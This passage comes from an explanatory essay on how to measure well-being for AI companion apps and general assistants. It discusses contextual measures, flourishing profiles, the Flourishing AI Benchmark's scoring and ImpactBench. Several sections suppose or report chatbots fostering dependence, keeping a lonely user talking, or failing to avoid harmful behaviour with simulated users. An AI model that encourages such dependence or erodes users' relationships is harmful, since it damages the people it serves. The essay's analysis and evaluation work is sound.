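Both conditions are necessary, and more of one can't make up for less of the other. A homework chatbot that raised a girl's marks but made her afraid to guess would fail to meet the second.

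Unlike the general theories, this one has fairly direct consequences for measurement. Researchers can't rely only on how children say they feel, because the first condition also depends on things like bullying and readiness for school. The questions have to change as children grow, and they mustn't automatically give disabled children lower scores. Comparisons between countries also become risky. Raghavan and Alexandrova note that Austria and Congo had each immunized 76% of one-year-olds against measles, which doesn't show that their health systems performed equally well.

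The theory doesn't define "successful future", which is a weakness. Raghavan and Alexandrova say that not every future counts, so teaching a child to pick pockets needn't be good for her even if it gives her a living. To measure success, they would rely on what a community broadly agrees it means to function well as an adult. But where a community expects girls to do nothing but housework, that agreement is part of what holds them back.

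Critics also ask whether hedonism can fail for children and still hold as a general theory. Besser, reviewing *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, finds it hard to see how it could. In an online discussion, the philosopher Jonathan Birch similarly objected to Alexandrova that someone who is a hedonist in general, but whose theories for particular groups are all about developing one's nature, seems to hold an incoherent view. Alexandrova conceded that this sounds incoherent but was reluctant to demand coherence, and suggested that such a person's real failing is keeping hedonist tools they never use. Her answer will better satisfy someone who wants a theory that works in practice than someone who wants to know whether hedonism is true. If it is true, the orphans' blankness is bad only because of how they feel, now or later, however useful the rival theory is.

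### Building a measure for a companion app

The same method would work for the nurse's chatbot. Suppose the company behind it wants a measure to help it decide, every few months, whether to keep, change or withdraw the product.

A company choosing a measure for its chatbot would start by naming the users and the purpose. According to Besser, Alexandrova thinks the right standard depends on who the person is, the inquirer's relationship to that person, and what the inquirer can do for them. The company might name adults who work nights and live alone, since "everyone who downloads the app" is probably too broad a group to say much about. It isn't these users' doctor or friend, and it can change its software but not their shifts, so it has little reason to score the chatbot on whether they like their jobs.

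Next the company would list what goes well or badly for these people. In the 3:16 interview, Alexandrova uses the example of families of children with special needs. She starts with the difficulties they face, such as dealing with the welfare system and balancing the needs of different family members, then looks for observable signs of how well they cope. Night workers finish when nobody they know is free, miss birthdays and sleep badly. The chatbot could ease some of this, but it could also keep the nurse up or replace her calls to her sister. The general theories are useful prompts here. A hedonist would ask whether the nurse enjoys the conversations, a desire theorist whether she would still want them if she saw how many hours they took, and a list theorist whether she has any friends.

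The company then has to show the list to night workers and let them change it. Alexandrova came to this view after the book. She has worked with Mark Fabian, the British anti-poverty charity Turn2us and people who had been through sudden financial hardship on an account of thriving for those facing it. Experts do miss things. Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Concepts and Measures of Children's Well-Being*, found little mention of identity, inclusion, safety or trust, all of which children with experience of care had raised when the UN consulted them. Night workers might tell the company that they have enough conversation but miss being included when other people make plans.

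Consultation also helps with disagreements about values. "The chatbot improves its users' well-being" is what Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, because it reports a cause and effect using a term, "well-being", that contains a judgement about what is good for people. Her procedure for such claims, as Besser describes it, is to state the judgement openly, check whether it is controversial, and if it is, consult the people it affects. Whether comfort from software counts as companionship is controversial, so the company shouldn't build an answer into its scoring without saying so and consulting the people affected.

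Only then would the company choose or write questions. The UCLA Loneliness Scale is an obvious candidate, but one of its items is about lacking companionship. A nurse who regards the chatbot as company might honestly answer "rarely", and her score would improve even if she had not seen anyone for a month. The company could keep the scale and add questions specifically about people, such as whether a friend or relative would come round if she were ill.

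The next step is to test the measure. McClimans lists three kinds of evidence that Alexandrova asks for. The first is a plausible theory of the construct, which the earlier steps supply. Second, people's answers should track the construct, so the company might ask some users to explain aloud why they answered as they did. Third, the scores should fit whatever else is known about the construct, including why it matters morally. For instance, night workers' loneliness scores should fall when they move to day shifts, but not merely because they have spent longer in the app. Alexandrova complains that in standard practice psychologists mostly check the statistics and skip the theory.

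Even if a measure passes these tests, its scores may not support much arithmetic. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that well-being varies too much from person to person to be a quantity with equal units. Alexandrova replies that well-being in a specific setting may be measurable even if general well-being isn't. McClimans thinks this reply is too hasty, since nothing in the tests shows that a drop from 60 to 50 on a loneliness scale is as large as a drop from 40 to 30. This seems right, so the nurse's company can reasonably use the scores to see whether users are getting lonelier, but it should be wary of adding up small gains across thousands of users.

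Finally, the company should write down the measure's limits. The measure would be for judging a companion product used by adult night workers over several months. It would not be for teenagers or for diagnosing anyone, and the company couldn't use it to decide whether the chatbot does more good than the sleep app. If engineers later wanted to train the chatbot on the scores, they would have to test the measure again for that use.

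### Lives that are bad in any setting

Local measures face an objection that Östlund calls the shared standard challenge. Torture, homelessness and unending addiction seem bad for people no matter who is assessing their well-being or why. If context determined what counts as well-being, it would be strange for these judgements never to vary, so perhaps everyone is applying the same standard.

Östlund accepts the judgements but denies that they reveal a complete standard. Some things are so bad for people that no local theory may count them as good. This constraint rules out some theories, but it doesn't establish what well-being consists in or require every measure to include every harm. Researchers studying prisoners of war should ask about torture, while those studying people recovering from addiction can usually leave it out.

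This reply is reasonable, but it makes contextualism less distinctive, since one short list now applies everywhere. That helps people building software, because a company could fit a different measure to each product and still hold all of them to the same few limits.

### Too many measures

A more practical complaint is that there would be too many measures. Alexandrova's examples of possible subjects run from toddlers to adopted toddlers to adopted toddlers with Down's syndrome. A company with three products, four main groups of users and five languages could have sixty versions to test. Small companies couldn't afford the testing, and outsiders couldn't compare the results. Companies would also be tempted to try several measures and publish the results from whichever one makes the product look best.

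Alexandrova answers the first worry by saying that a mid-level theory should be only as specific as its purpose requires, and that the group has to be one about which researchers can generalize. If nurses and security guards on night shifts turn out to have much the same difficulties, one measure will do for both. Mitchell and Alexandrova admit that widely used scales have advantages, including easier comparison between studies, but point out that researchers rarely have to choose between life satisfaction alone and nothing. A company could report a common scale next to its local one. It could also announce which measure it will use before the trial begins, to guard against the temptation to pick a flattering one. The approach would still be expensive, so it probably makes sense for products that many people rely on, or that serve people who are easily harmed, and much less sense for a recipe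 app.

Comparisons between products are harder. In Daily Nous' *Philosophy of Well-Being*, a discussion on a philosophy news site, a reader asked how to choose between well-being as development economists define it and as developmental psychologists define it. The reply was that this choice would be a new context and would need its own, more general concept, which people would have to justify on political and practical grounds. So an executive dividing engineers between the chatbot and the sleep app would need a third measure, broader than either product's own. Supporters of a general account can fairly say that they wanted such a measure all along, but this one would have no authority over the local measures outside the decision it was made for.

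### An assistant with no single context

Measures fitted to each use are hardest to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because fitting one requires naming a user and a purpose, and the assistant has many kinds of users and no fixed purpose. In one evening a nurse might ask it to check a drug interaction, rewrite an email about swapping shifts, and tell her whether she was unfair to her sister.

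Purposes can also change in the middle of a conversation. In one of Fletcher's variations on the Masha story, Masha tells the stranger that she's fine but that her life is going terribly. The stranger can't then just say "I'm glad you're OK", because Masha has changed what they are talking about. The nurse could do the same by mentioning, while the assistant is fixing her email, that she hasn't spoken to anyone all week. A measure of email editing would score the conversation a success however the assistant responded to that.

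The company could sort conversations by purpose and use a different measure for each. This would work reasonably well for drug interactions and emails, where the user's needs are fairly clear, but it would miss effects that build up across purposes. Suppose the assistant gives the nurse good advice about her sister, good help with her rota and good company at four in the morning, and she gradually stops asking other people for anything. The assistant could still score well on every separate measure at each step.

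The alternative is to treat "an assistant that someone uses for most things" as its own context and build a measure for it, as the reply on Daily Nous would suggest. That measure would have to cover the user's health, work, friendships and ability to manage without the assistant. Consulting users would help to draw up the list, but they would rank these things differently, and a single score would have to favour some users' priorities over others'.

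## The case for several goods weighed by the user

If people who use the same assistant disagree about whether sleep matters more than friendship, the company that runs it could let each of them decide. Supporters of this third position think that a good life has several parts and that no theory of well-being is secure enough to rank them for everyone. The company would still measure health, friendship, money and so on, but it would report each one separately and let the user decide how much each counts.

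You can accept the profile without accepting that users should set the weights. For example, a government might publish a profile and let parliament weight it.

### Profiles

AI researchers have borrowed heavily from a profile of flourishing by Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good". As Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues explain in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025), VanderWeele chose five domains that nearly everyone wants and that people want for their own sake. They are happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, a sense of purpose, good character, and close relationships. People don't want money for its own sake, but a longer version of the measure adds financial and material stability because it helps people keep the other five.

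Suppose the nurse rates the five domains from 0 to 10 before she starts using a general-purpose assistant, and again three months later.

| Domain | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | 6.5 | 7 |
| Health | 5 | 6.5 |
| Meaning and purpose | 7 | 7 |
| Character and virtue | 8 | 8 |
| Close relationships | 6 | 4.5 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.6 |

A company that looked only at the average would call this a small success. The full profile shows that she is healthier but her relationships have got worse, and she may or may not think that was worth it. For this reason, *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recommends profiles as the default for public reporting. It also recommends that evaluators record who gains and who loses, how long the change lasts, how good the evidence is, and what would probably have happened without the AI.

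The IEEE, a professional association for engineers, turned a similar idea into a procedure in 2020. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the procedure, explain in *IEEE 7010* that it is a "recommended practice", which sets out what organizations should do rather than what they must do. A company first asks users, and anyone else its product might affect, what they expect to happen. It then picks indicators from twelve domains: affect, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. It collects data from users, and from similar people for comparison, before the product is in use and again afterwards, and displays the indicators together on a dashboard. The company uses the results to improve the product, then repeats the process.

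Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, build on this with an imaginary assistant that suggests games, books and online content to parents. Its makers hope it will help disadvantaged families most, but worry that parents will spend less time with their children or that the children will get addicted to screens. So they bring in parents, nurseries, regulators and local government, who keep reviewing the list of measures for anything missing.

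This is a sensible way to find out how a product affects people, but it is voluntary and slow, and Schiff and colleagues had no case studies to report when they wrote. Even with a dashboard, somebody still has to make the hard decision of whether to keep the product if the children learn more words but see less of their parents.

### A benchmark of answers

Hilliard and colleagues took an easier approach with their Flourishing AI Benchmark, which the technology company Gloo released in July 2025. It tests chatbots on VanderWeele's six domains plus a seventh, faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regards religious community as a way to achieve flourishing rather than part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because surveys link an active church life with doing well in other areas. That is an odd reason, because if churchgoing matters by making people happier and less lonely, scoring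 it separately counts the same benefit twice. Their other reason, that many religious people see communion with God as central to a good life, is better but applies only to those people.

The original benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have fixed answers, and many of these come from existing exams for language models. The rest ask for advice, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" A second language model, acting as an expert in the relevant dimension, grades each reply by answering 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply considers long-term effects. Judges for the other dimensions also grade the reply if they rate it relevant to theirs. For example, a chatbot that answers a question about retirement savings by suggesting a talk with the family can also earn a score for relationships.

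Each dimension has separate scores for correct answers, advice on its own questions, and advice on the other dimensions' questions. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest of 28 models, with 72 out of 100, but it scored only 43 for Faith. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives the latest results and covers 36 models. The best four scored 83 or 84, below the 90 that Hilliard and colleagues chose, somewhat arbitrarily by their own account, as the threshold for strong alignment with flourishing. Average scores ranged from 70 for Character to 84 for Finances and Relationships, with Meaning at 74.

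Not all of the rise since 2025 is progress. The average Faith score rose from 35 in July 2025 to 79 that December, but Gloo cut the question set to 807 between those dates. Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* that a review panel had found too many fixed-answer questions about faith and character, and some questions that were too abstract or culturally sensitive to grade well. These were good reasons to change the test, but the old and new scores aren't comparable.

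More importantly, these scores measure how one language model rates another's answers, not what happens to users. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether people flourish on a chatbot's advice would require following them over time. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) gives the example of a thorough answer about treatments for chronic foot pain that scored 21 out of 100, partly because it cited no sources, but nobody checked whether the advice helped anyone with that pain.

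A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), gets closer to real use by running 48,540 six-turn conversations between ten chatbots and simulated teenagers and adults. It scored the chatbots on 809 metrics covering people's psychological, physical and social lives. The chatbots showed the behaviour experts wanted in 68.7% of evaluations, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Six turns are enough to show that a chatbot keeps encouraging someone to depend on it, which a single reply might not reveal. But because the users are simulated, the results show how chatbots behave, not how that behaviour affects people.

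### Combining scores is a choice about values

Suppose one assistant scores 90 for health, 90 for finances and 30 for relationships, and another scores 70 for all three.

| | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 90, 90, 30 | 70 | 62 | 30 |
| Second assistant | 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, so the first assistant gets ∛(90 × 90 × 30) ≈ 62. The two assistants tie on the arithmetic mean, differ by about 8 points on the geometric mean, and differ by 40 if only the weakest score counts.

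You cannot determine from data alone which method is right, because choosing one means taking a view on how far one good can make up for another. With the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain in health always makes up for a one-point loss in relationships. With the geometric mean, the percentage change matters. If the first assistant's relationships score dropped from 30 to 27, its health score would have to rise from 90 to 100 to compensate. Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area could not hide weakness in another. Skytland and colleagues defend the same choice on theological grounds, arguing that it reflects the premise that flourishing requires coherence across the whole of life.

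In practice, an overall score calculated as a geometric mean can hide large changes in individual components. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the share of fixed-answer Character questions that GPT-5.1 answered correctly fell from 83% to 37%. Because the drop affects only one of the 21 component scores, it would by itself lower an overall score of 83 to about 80. GPT-5.1's actual overall score fell from 83 to 79.

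The choice of measures can matter more than how you average them. Switching o3's seven scores from the geometric to the arithmetic mean raises its overall score from 72 to 73, while dropping Faith raises it to 78.

The scoring also includes implicit weights. Three of the judge's 25 questions are about whether a reply refers to or follows the principles of the dimension in question. Together they carry twelve points, more than a third of what a reply can earn, while whether the reply would plausibly make someone's life feel better in the long run carries one. Even when the seven dimensions count equally, those with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. In July 2025, models' Happiness scores ranged from 51 to 72, while their Character scores ranged from 34 to 87. Much of the spread in Character came from multiple-choice questions about which of two acts is clearly wrong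 by ordinary American moral standards in 2020, on which models got anywhere from 6% to 80% right. Those questions therefore strongly affected which chatbots looked best for human flourishing.

Letting users set the weights makes the weights visible, but not easy to choose. Suppose the nurse would score 80 for rest and 40 for friendship with one version of the assistant, and 60 and 65 with another. If she weights the two equally, the second version scores higher, by 62.5 to 60. If rest counts for 70%, the first does, by 68 to 61.5. The two versions tie when rest counts for about 56%. She may well know that rest matters more to her than friendship at the moment, but hardly anybody knows whether to give it a weight of 52% or 60%. It would probably be better to ask her about concrete exchanges, such as whether she would give up one evening a month with her sister to sleep half an hour longer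 every day, and work out the weights from her answers.

Another option is not to combine the scores at all. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a benchmark that maps how language models trade values off against each other and leaves people to decide, through democratic debate, what should change. This works for a report that people will read and argue about, but it can't work for a target, because the assistant has to decide at noon whether to keep the nurse talking and can't wait for the debate to finish.

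### Who should set the target

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for leaving the target to users and their communities. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity. They argue that work on AI alignment, which tries to make systems do what people intend, has focused mostly on preventing harm, much as psychology once focused mostly on mental illness. A system can follow all its rules without doing people any good. They want systems to support flourishing in a way that is "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored". Polycentric here means that many institutions share oversight and none controls it alone.

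The case for several goods starts from disagreement about what makes a life good. Aristotle thought a good life consisted of virtuous activity, Confucian writers emphasize harmony and obligations to others, and Buddhists seek freedom from craving. An assistant that kept giving a Buddhist pleasant experiences might be working against her aim. The trade-offs among the parts of a good life also differ between children and adults, and between poor and rich people. Good lives often include struggle, moral conflict and even suffering, which a system that maximized happiness would presumably try to remove.

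These are good reasons to doubt that one number will do for everyone, but weaker reasons for letting users weigh the goods themselves. Experts could build separate measures for children and adults, whose needs differ, without letting either group set the weights. Laukkonen and colleagues also stress that people routinely misjudge what will make them better off, which sounds more like an argument for overruling them.

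They answer this by separating what the system does from who authorized it. They contrast "consented guidance", in which a user asks the system to help her live up to her own longer-term goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals for her. If, on her day off, the nurse tells the assistant to end conversations at noon, it's doing what she asked when it ends one on Tuesday, even if she would rather keep talking. If the company had decided that night workers should be in bed by noon, the same behaviour would be paternalistic. This seems right, because people ask friends to stop them ordering another drink but resent strangers who try to.

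They would also spread the decision beyond individuals. They argue that knowledge about what makes a life good is scattered among many people, so any central attempt to define it ends in paternalism or worse. Their example of central control is China, where the law requires generative AI to reflect core socialist values. They would prefer something closer to a market, in which a parent could buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity and run it on top of a general model. They also point to an experiment in which about a thousand Americans helped draft principles for one of Anthropic's models. The resulting model was less biased and did equally well on standard tests, though that isn't evidence that it made anyone's life better.

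The homeschooling package shows where the proposal is weakest, because the parent chooses a target that the child has to live with. Adults can be in a similar position if their employer or church picks the package. Laukkonen and colleagues want people to be free to leave, but a ten-year-old can't. The scheme also isn't neutral between ways of life, as they more or less admit, because it favours values that leave room for liberty and pluralism, and some communities reject both.

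### An opt-in mode

Anderson and colleagues propose a more modest plan, in which companies would keep serving people's immediate preferences for tasks like coding and summarizing, and offer a separate well-being mode to anyone who wanted help with relationships, habits or hard decisions. Users would choose the assistant's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them when it matters.

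Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who is slow to reply. "They're probably just busy" is a good answer once. After several weeks of hearing it, the user may have put off facing the obvious, but ratings of individual replies would not have counted against the chatbot. The researchers would therefore measure later outcomes, such as regret, clarity and progress towards the user's goals.

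They would use both general scales and measures specific to the decision. If the nurse asks for help deciding whether to give up night work, the company could ask her three months later whether she regrets her choice. It could also compare scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale or the PERMA questionnaire across everyone in a study. The specific question is more likely to pick up the effect of the advice, and the general scale might show that people who are happy with their decisions are no happier with their lives. In training, the assistant would have separate targets, including support, truthfulness and the user's agency, weighted according to the role she had picked.

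One objection is that nobody can measure long-run outcomes well enough. Follow-up answers are noisy and few, and collecting them could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that this is difficult and want the data to be minimal, voluntary and private. They reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which also affects people's lives in the long run, and nobody audits those effects. That is a good answer to a company that wants to keep maximizing engagement, but not to someone who thinks it should maximize neither engagement nor well-being. Relying on volunteers is also a problem, because people who choose a well-being mode and then answer surveys about it probably differ from everyone else. The company could partly solve this by randomly assigning volunteers to the well-being mode or the ordinary one.

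The other main objection is paternalism. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, get a short reason whenever the assistant pushed back, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. This removes most of the coercion but also some of the benefit. If the nurse can turn off the coach with one tap, she will be most tempted to do it at the moment she set it up for. A setting that took a day to change would hold her to her plan, but it would also do so on the day her plan really had changed. Anderson and colleagues suggest the gentler option of having the assistant slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether she wants a different mode.

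### Goals that the system helped to form

Letting users set the weights assumes that the weights are really theirs. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that technology and social surroundings constantly shape what people want, and they raise this as an objection to systems that simply serve preferences. The same objection applies to user-set weights. If the nurse spends six months talking mostly to an assistant, she may come to care less about friends and lower the weight she gives them. The assistant would then serve her stated goals perfectly, but its own influence would have made those goals easier to meet.

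Laukkonen and colleagues argue for this but don't measure it, so it's hard to say how large the effect is. A company could find out by randomly assigning users to different versions of the assistant, asking for their weights at the start and again after six months, and comparing how the groups' weights changed. A change wouldn't always be bad, since people also change their minds after good advice. But if users of the more talkative version came to value friendship less, the company would have a reason to question their new weights. It could show the nurse her old and new answers and ask which she stands by, preferably outside a conversation with the assistant.

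Defaults are a more ordinary problem. If one user in twenty changes the settings, the company has chosen the weights for the other nineteen, even if it advertises user control. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can steer people even when the mode is optional, and want companies to audit all three. A company could instead make everyone choose during set-up, but people in a hurry will tend to accept whichever option is easiest to select. Since some default is unavoidable, it should probably be one that users could easily live with if they never looked at it, with modest aims for changing them and firm limits on serious harm.

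### Different countries, different lives

Companies might hope to choose better defaults by looking at what people value in different places. The obvious source is the Global Flourishing Study, which is following about 200,000 people in 22 countries. Hilliard and colleagues report that, on average across those countries, people rated their lives higher if they were older, married, retired, or better educated, or if they went to religious services more than once a week. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude from the study that social connection and childhood experiences matter in many places, while the trade-offs between goods depend on context.

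How well people are doing in each domain is different from how much they care about it. If people in one country report more meaning and weaker relationships than people in another, they may value relationships less, or they may just have fewer friends than they would like. A company that set its defaults from such figures could give people less help with loneliness in the countries where they are loneliest. To get weights, researchers would have to ask people about trade-offs directly, and even then a national average would fit some people poorly, such as a devout person in a secular country.

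People can also give a good the same weight but mean different things by it. An atheist and a Baptist who both gave "meaning and purpose" a fifth of the total would still want different advice. Skytland and colleagues in effect tested this by scoring 20 models with a Christian rubric and Christian expert judges, on the same 807 questions as the general version. Overall scores were about 17 points lower than under the general version, and Faith scores were 31 points lower. In Gloo's June 2026 results, the average for Faith was 80 under the general rubric and 50 under the Christian one, while Health differed less, at 81 and 75.

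Gloo has an interest in this result because it also trains models on Christian material. In December 2025, those models scored between 72 and 85 for Faith on the Christian version, while no model from the leading American labs reached 60. The finding may still be right, but it shows how much the scores depend on who writes the rubric. If users are to weigh the goods for themselves, they need some say over what each one means. This is a reason for Gloo to return to building measures with the people who will use them.

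### Serving choices instead

All of this effort might suggest that systems shouldn't aim at well-being at all. On this view an assistant is a tool. People don't expect a word processor to improve their lives, and most would be annoyed by one designed to do so. The nurse can decide for herself whether to sleep, ring her sister or talk to a chatbot until two in the afternoon, and the assistant should help with whatever she picks. She doesn't have to fill in questionnaires about her private life, and the company doesn't need a theory of well-being or a set of weights.

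This view differs from the desire theory of well-being, because someone can think that people often choose badly and still think a company has no right to correct them. Anderson and colleagues take seriously a version of this view, which holds that training on people's preferences is the right default because it produces systems that are broadly usable and don't moralize. They keep that default and only want an alternative to exist.

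"What she chooses" is often unclear. The nurse chose to keep talking, but on her day off she also chose to be asleep by noon. A system that serves choices has to decide which one to serve, and if it goes by the latest click, it favours impulse. The usual training method doesn't follow users' choices very closely either. Laukkonen and colleagues cite an argument by Zhi-Xuan and others that the people who rate chatbot replies are judging whether a reply is helpful and harmless, rather than reporting what they personally want. Helpfulness and harmlessness are already standards for how an assistant ought to behave.

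When a user wants an email edited or code fixed, serving her choice is nearly always enough, because she knows what she wants and can see whether she got it. Relying on her choice is less convincing when she consults a chatbot about her sister every night, because its replies help shape what she wants next. Even then, a company could use well-being as a check without making it the target.

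## Do different well-being scales measure one thing?

A company that uses well-being as a check or a target needs to know how much a single score leaves out. If scales of mood, meaning, friendship and life satisfaction all reflect one underlying dimension, whatever raises one raises the rest, and the company loses little by picking one general scale. The choice of weights also matters little, because any set of weights would rank the company's products in much the same order. If the scales reflect several dimensions, a chatbot can improve a user's mood while their friendships get worse, and a general score may hardly move. Supporters of a general account could still want one number in that case, but they would have to defend its weights.

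### How factor analysis works

Psychologists usually approach this question with factor analysis, a method for finding the fewest dimensions that could account for people's answers to many survey questions.

Researchers give several hundred people or more all the questions and calculate how strongly each pair of questions, or each pair of short scales, correlates. They then look for a single hidden dimension, called a factor, that could explain all the correlations. A scale's correlation with the factor is called its loading. If one factor accounts for everything two scales share, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose happiness has a loading of 0.9, life satisfaction 0.8 and meaning 0.7. Happiness and life satisfaction should then correlate at 0.72, happiness and meaning at 0.63, and life satisfaction and meaning at 0.56. If the real figures are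 close to these, one factor is enough. If some are far off, the researchers add a second factor and try again.

Psychologists call a factor general when it accounts for most of what many scales share. Squaring a scale's loading on the factor gives the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.7 leaves about half unexplained.

Random noise makes scales look less alike than they are. To correct for this, researchers divide the correlation between two scales by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two scales correlate at 0.7 and each has a reliability of 0.8, the estimated true correlation is 0.7 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.875. Factor analysis makes a similar correction, provided that the noise in each answer is unrelated to the noise in the others. If people answer every question too cheerfully on a sunny day, the scales will correlate more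 strongly than they should, and the correction will inflate the correlation further.

Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) point out in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* that a factor "explains" people's answers only by summarizing them, without identifying their cause. Good sleep, good company and good moods could produce a general factor just by making one another more likely.

### Evidence for a general factor

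*Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) reports some of the strongest evidence that general well-being scales measure the same thing. The study surveyed 517 American adults to compare two models, subjective well-being and PERMA. Subjective well-being combines life satisfaction, happiness and a lack of negative emotions. PERMA's inventor, Martin Seligman, and his colleagues compare it to the instruments in a car, where a driver wants a speedometer and a fuel gauge rather than one dial for how the car is doing.

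The two models gave almost the same result. The estimated correlation between their underlying factors was 0.98, and 0.95 when the researchers left out happiness and positive emotion, which the models share. The factors also had nearly identical relationships with 24 character strengths, such as gratitude and curiosity. When the researchers sorted people by their pattern of scores, they found three groups, who scored low, medium or high on everything. If there were different kinds of well-being, some people should have had mixed scores, such as high on meaning and low on happiness.

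Larger studies have also found strong correlations between different kinds of well-being. Goodman and colleagues cite Longo and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.97 between positive feelings and positive functioning among 41,461 people. In an earlier study of 7,617 people, Disabato and colleagues found correlations above 0.90 between pleasure-based and meaning-based well-being in each of seven world regions.

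The two bundles of scales give nearly the same total, but the scales inside them aren't interchangeable. The eight short scales that Goodman and colleagues used correlated with one another at only 0.61 on average. If a single factor produced those correlations and every scale had the same loading, the factor would account for about 61% of the variation in each scale. The other 39% would be noise plus whatever is specific to what each scale measures, such as relationships or meaning. Engagement, for instance, correlated with relationships at 0.37. The engagement scale was unreliable (its reliability was 0.58, against 0.86 for relationships), but correcting for unreliability in both scales raises the correlation only to about 0.52. Goodman and colleagues similarly describe well-being as one factor with distinct facets.

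The study's method may also have increased the agreement between the scales. Participants answered every well-being question in one online sitting, using the same five response options, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The researchers acknowledge that participants who rushed could have made the scores artificially similar.

### Evidence for several dimensions

Other researchers get much lower correlations. Goodman and colleagues describe work by Joshanloo, who compared subjective well-being, psychological well-being (which includes autonomy and personal growth) and social well-being. The three factors correlated at 0.36 to 0.60, and in later Dutch, New Zealand and Iranian samples no correlation was higher than 0.71.

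Part of the difference comes from the method. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which scales belong to which factor, and usually let each scale load on only one. If people's sense of meaning is related to both factors, the model can account for that only by raising the estimated correlation between the factors. Joshanloo used a more exploratory method in which any scale can load on any factor. When Goodman and colleagues tried this on their own data, the correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.85. The factors also no longer matched the two models. Relationships grouped with happiness and life satisfaction, while engagement, meaning and accomplishment formed a separate group.

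Since 0.85 is still well above Joshanloo's figures, the choice of scales probably matters too. The case for a single dimension seems fairly good for questions about how people feel and how they rate their lives. It is weaker when researchers also ask about people's social lives, which is a problem for anyone evaluating a companion chatbot.

Two recent chatbot trials show how much the choice of scoring method can affect what researchers report about well-being. In one, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 British adults 23 questions from four scales, covering general well-being, depression and anxiety, loneliness, and social connectedness. Their analysis produced an emotional factor and a social factor, which they reported separately. The two correlated at only 0.39, so each accounted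 for about 15% of the variation in the other.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 people to complete a much broader set of about ten questionnaires, including ones on sleep, physical symptoms and feelings about work. They wanted a single measure, so they set their software to extract exactly one factor from 90 questions. That factor accounted for 27.3% of the variation in the answers. Some of the rest was noise, but some must have been real differences in how people slept or felt about their jobs.

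Both choices were reasonable, but they limited what each trial could detect. If a chatbot had improved people's mood but made them lonelier, Kirk and colleagues could have seen both effects, while Luettgau and colleagues' single score would have partly cancelled them out. Luettgau and colleagues did check depression and anxiety separately, which is a sensible precaution when reporting a single score.

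### Correlated scores can still move apart

All the correlations so far compare different people. People who score high on one scale tend to score high on another, but that doesn't mean a product that raises one score will raise the other. Taller people weigh more on average, for example, but losing weight doesn't make a person shorter.

Suppose rest and friendship scores correlate at 0.7 among night workers. A sleep app then raises everyone's rest score by 0.3 SD and lowers everyone's friendship score by 0.2 SD. The correlation stays at exactly 0.7, because shifting everyone's scores on a scale by the same amount doesn't change how people compare with one another. Factor analyses run before and after the app would give identical results.

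This worry is plausible because correlations between people mostly reflect differences that existed long before any app. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people's scores on the general factor correlated at 0.89 or more between any two of the three surveys, the last of which came two to three weeks after the others. Health, money and temperament probably account for much of that stability, and a chatbot doesn't change any of them much in a few weeks. Goodman and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so the 0.98 correlation they found can't show whether an intervention would move both scales.

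Conversely, scores on two scales that correlate weakly between people may rise together when a change improves what both scales measure. For example, moving to day shifts might improve both sleep and friendships.

A supporter of a general account can reasonably reply that a single measure doesn't need a general factor. *The Validity of Well-Being Measures* (2019) describes a model in which feeling good and feeling bad are separate experiences that together make up a person's balance of feelings. The model assumes nothing about how the two correlate. In the same way, a household's total spending on rent and food is the sum of the two, whether or not households with higher rents also spend more on food. Well-being could be one thing with several fairly independent parts. But then factor analysis can't justify the general score, and supporters of the score have to explain why each part gets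 the weight it does.

### Does passing the tests make a scale valid?

Even a perfect general factor wouldn't show that the scales measure well-being, since factor analysis can only summarize answers to the questions researchers chose to ask. To show that a scale measures what it should, psychologists rely on construct validation, which means checking that scores behave as they would expect from existing knowledge. Alexandrova and Haybron describe how the Satisfaction with Life Scale passed this test. One factor accounted for 66% of the variation in its five items. Scores correlated strongly with other measures of life satisfaction and less strongly with measures of mood or self-esteem. They also correlated at 0.43 with ratings from extended interviews with 53 elderly people in Illinois, which is adequate by the field's standards.

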